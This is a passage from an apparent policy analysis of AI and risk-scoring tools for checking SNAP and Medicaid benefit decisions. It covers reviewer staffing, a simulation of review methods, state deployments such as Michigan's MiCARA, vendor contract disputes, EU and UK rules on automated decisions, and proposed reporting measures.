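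The three reviewers could instead rush, spending just under two minutes on each flag, but this is better than leaving flags unchecked only if they still fix more than 30% of the real errors. Or the agency could hold the 1,500 unchecked decisions until reviewers can check them. Three reviewers have time for only 100 extra flags in a normal week, so clearing the backlog would take 15 weeks, with people waiting for their money the whole time. Four reviewers would start with a backlog of 1,200 and clear it in three weeks. The fourth reviewer looks unnecessary in a normal week, so a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut that post.

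Correcting errors also takes more time than checking for them. If each correction takes half an hour, the 512 corrections in a normal week take 256 hours, which requires about ten more workers. An agency that staffs only the checking has planned for about a fifth of the work, and its ordinary caseworkers will have to do the rest.

### A simulation of AI review for food benefits

The assumptions about flags in that example come from Chohlas-Wood, who simulated and compared three ways of checking SNAP decisions before payment. The study used federal audit records for fiscal year 2024 from 48 states and the District of Columbia. Of these 49 jurisdictions, 27 had a payment error rate of 6% or more, the level at which states will have to start paying part of the benefits.

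With risk scores alone, a statistical model ranks the cases and reviewers search the riskiest for errors. They spend ten minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, with the even chance of a fix mentioned earlier. With AI alone, a language model compares the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered, and reviewers check the discrepancies it flags. The figures come from the staffing example, except that the 80% flag rate applies only to errors the tool could detect, which excludes errors such as a job the applicant never mentioned. In the combined method, reviewers check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

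The table gives the number of the 27 jurisdictions that each method brought below 6%:

| | Main assumptions | AI can detect fewer kinds of error | AI can detect more kinds of error | Reviewers fix 60% of flagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 | 14 | 27 | 17 |
| Risk scores only | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Combined | 26 | 25 | 27 | 24 |

Checking only the AI flags brought California below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed, but in Massachusetts reviewers checked every flag and the state was still above 6%. Combining flags with risk scores therefore works in more jurisdictions and usually costs less, though AI flags alone could be cheaper in five states, including Nevada and Arizona. In the median jurisdiction where both combined review and risk scores alone worked, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much.

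That sevenfold difference depends heavily on the assumption that an ordinary check takes ten minutes. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check both earned and unearned income, a job that takes 20 minutes in the simulation. When he halved the time for ordinary checks, the ratio fell from 7 to 3.5. Halving the time again, to match the state's pace, would probably bring the ratio a little below 2. Reviewers working that fast may find fewer errors, so the true ratio could be higher.

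The AI tool is hypothetical, so its accuracy is assumed. The costs leave out building the tool and fixing the errors. The audit records exclude ineligible households, which made the starting error rates lower than the official ones and the target easier to reach. The finding that some human search is still needed is more reliable than any of the numbers because it follows from applicants leaving things out. Chohlas-Wood did not measure wrongful refusals or delays, and says real trials should.

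### Why states are buying these tools

USDA puts the national payment error rate at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. Under the 2025 budget law, a state will pay 5% of its benefit costs if its error rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 October 2027. States with rates of 13.33% or more get an extra year or two, so a state at 14% could start paying later than one at 13%.

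Those dates may change. On 6 December 2026, leaders of the agriculture committees in both houses of Congress published a bill that would postpone the charges until fiscal year 2030 (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). Congress has not passed it. Current law already bases the 2030 charges on errors made in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so today's errors could still lead to charges even if the bill passes.

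The same law raised the states' share of administrative costs from about half to 75% in October 2026. Each reviewer therefore costs a state about 50% more, just as the penalty for errors approaches. That makes software look attractive, but Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards around it.

Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89% in fiscal year 2025. The state is spending $37.5 million to lower it and could otherwise face a bill of about $300 million, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). Its effort includes the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), the case-scanning tool mentioned earlier. MiCARA combines AI with fixed rules, and States Newsroom reports that it runs on Google's Vertex AI platform.

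In March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, compares that sum with all 17,500 reviews, which would be under $9 each. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* attributes it to about 1,500 reviews, or $100 each. Both figures are based on potential errors, and Michigan has not disclosed how many of the flags were wrong.

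The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has requested records of inaccurate or fabricated output and records showing whether the department followed federal guidelines on disclosing the AI's impact. One of its lawyers also asked how the tool handles complicated applications and applicants whose first language is not English. Knezek's description of the tool as targeting both payment errors and cases "most likely for fraud" is another concern, because most payment errors are unintentional and a caseworker who believes a flag means fraud may treat the applicant differently. The department could answer much of this by publishing the number of flags, the share that staff confirmed, and the number of refusals that began with a flag and were reversed at a hearing.

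Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that ranks cases by risk. SAS says the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000, and Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning. These sums cover the technology but not the staff who check the flagged cases.

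### Who pays when the software is wrong

The best evidence on contracts concerns older, mostly rule-based systems. At least 25 US states have hired Deloitte to build or run the software that decides who gets Medicaid and, in some states, food benefits. KFF Health News valued those contracts at $6 billion or more in 2024.

A lot of money depends on whether a problem counts as a "defect". Deloitte says it repairs defects without charge and bills for "change requests", such as a new policy, but Deloitte and its client can disagree about whether a fix is a repair or a change. In Florida, new mothers became entitled to 12 months of Medicaid after giving birth, and in 2023 officials found that the system had gone back to giving some of them two months. A state employee called this a glitch. A Deloitte manager testified that it was not a defect, that Deloitte had fixed it without charge anyway,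 and that a separate defect might have caused some mothers to lose coverage.

In Kentucky, a system error helped cut off a woman's Medicaid in June 2023 and kept her from reapplying online. A lawyer quickly got her coverage back, but the state took ten months to put a first fix in place. The state called the problem a "limitation of the system" and handled it as a change request, which cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours.

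The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing Medicaid systems and 75% of the cost of running them. If either share applied to the fix, Kentucky paid between about $52,000 and $131,000 of its cost. A state therefore has only a weak financial reason to argue that a change request is really a defect, while the contractor has a strong one to argue that it isn't. The Deloitte manager accepted under cross-examination that extra hours mean more revenue.

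Contracts also limit how much correction a state can order. Many cap the hours or the number of changes each year, so fixes wait behind changes for new policies. In Texas, staff were using 45 workarounds in 2023 while they waited for permanent fixes, one of them nearly 14 years old. A state official said complex workarounds can make cases take longer. Caseworkers spend that extra time, and the contract does not include it.

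In Tennessee, the maximum for work outside the original contract rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The state says it does not pay for vendor errors and that the increase covered modernisation and new federal requirements. That may well be true of most of the increase. A federal judge found in 2024 that Tennessee had broken the law in how it ended people's coverage. Deloitte, the contractor, was not a defendant. By July 2026, NPR valued Deloitte's Tennessee contract at $1.12 billion over a decade.

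Deloitte's defence is that the states own these systems and decide what they should do, and that millions of people get their benefits through them every day. A contractor indeed cannot guarantee decisions that depend on changing state policy. But it can agree a set of test cases with the agency before launch, with the right answer for each, and the two can update the set whenever the policy changes. One test case could be a mother who gave birth last month and should have 12 months of coverage. If the software later got a test case wrong, the contractor would pay for the repair and for finding and correcting the affected cases. The contractor would charge more for such a contract, but the agency would know the price of errors before it signed.

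None of this compensates claimants. An agency could automatically add a fixed sum to the arrears for each week it wrongly withheld a benefit. Even a small sum would move some of the claimants' losses into the agency's budget, where a manager would see them.

Liss and Pradhan (2026) report in *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* that in October 2026, three Democratic senators recommended stricter federal standards after a year's inquiry into Deloitte and three other contractors. The recommendations are not binding unless the federal Medicaid agency or Congress adopts them.

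### What the law requires in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, whether the software uses AI or fixed rules. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The organisation normally has a month to respond, which it can extend by two more. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so these rules may still apply when a person merely approves the software's answer.

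The EU's AI Act goes further on oversight. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, who must be able to override or stop the system. Public bodies must also assess the risks before first use and describe how they will oversee the system and handle complaints. For benefit decisions, these duties now start in December 2027. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt.

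The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of the GDPR rule on solely automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now make these decisions more freely, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant decisions of this kind, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

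None of these laws sets a number of reviewers, a minimum time per case or a catch rate. An agency in the EU could argue that three reviewers with the right training and authority satisfy the AI Act even in the week when flags triple. A court might reply that people with two minutes a case lack the necessary support, or that their involvement isn't meaningful, but only after the harm had happened. The GDPR's one-month limit does more to force an agency to employ enough staff, although it helps only people who make a request.

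### What to report

An agency can publish the results of these choices in a few lines. The figures below are for the normal week in the staffing example. Like the earlier estimate of cleanup hours, they assume that claimants get half the released errors corrected, and that each correction takes six hours of staff time and ten hours of the claimant's time. In the week when flags triple and only three reviewers are available, the claimants' hours rise from 1,440 to 9,120. The restoration times are invented. The agency should count them from the day the payment stopped to the day the money arrived, and include people who are still waiting, because leaving those people out makes the process look faster than it is.

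| Measure | How to obtain it | Normal week |
|---|---|---|
| Output error rate | Blind re-decision of a random sample of outputs | 8% |
| Catch rate | Share of those errors that staff corrected in time | 64% |
| Released error rate | The same sample, checked against the final decisions | 2.9% |
| Reviewers' hours | Time records | 67 |
| Caseworkers' hours fixing errors before release | Time records or diaries | 256 |
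| Staff hours on errors after release | Call, review and appeal records | 864 |
| Claimants' hours | Survey of a random sample of people whose decisions changed | 1,440 |
| Time to restore a wrongly stopped entitlement | Payment records | Median 5 weeks; slowest tenth over 20 weeks |
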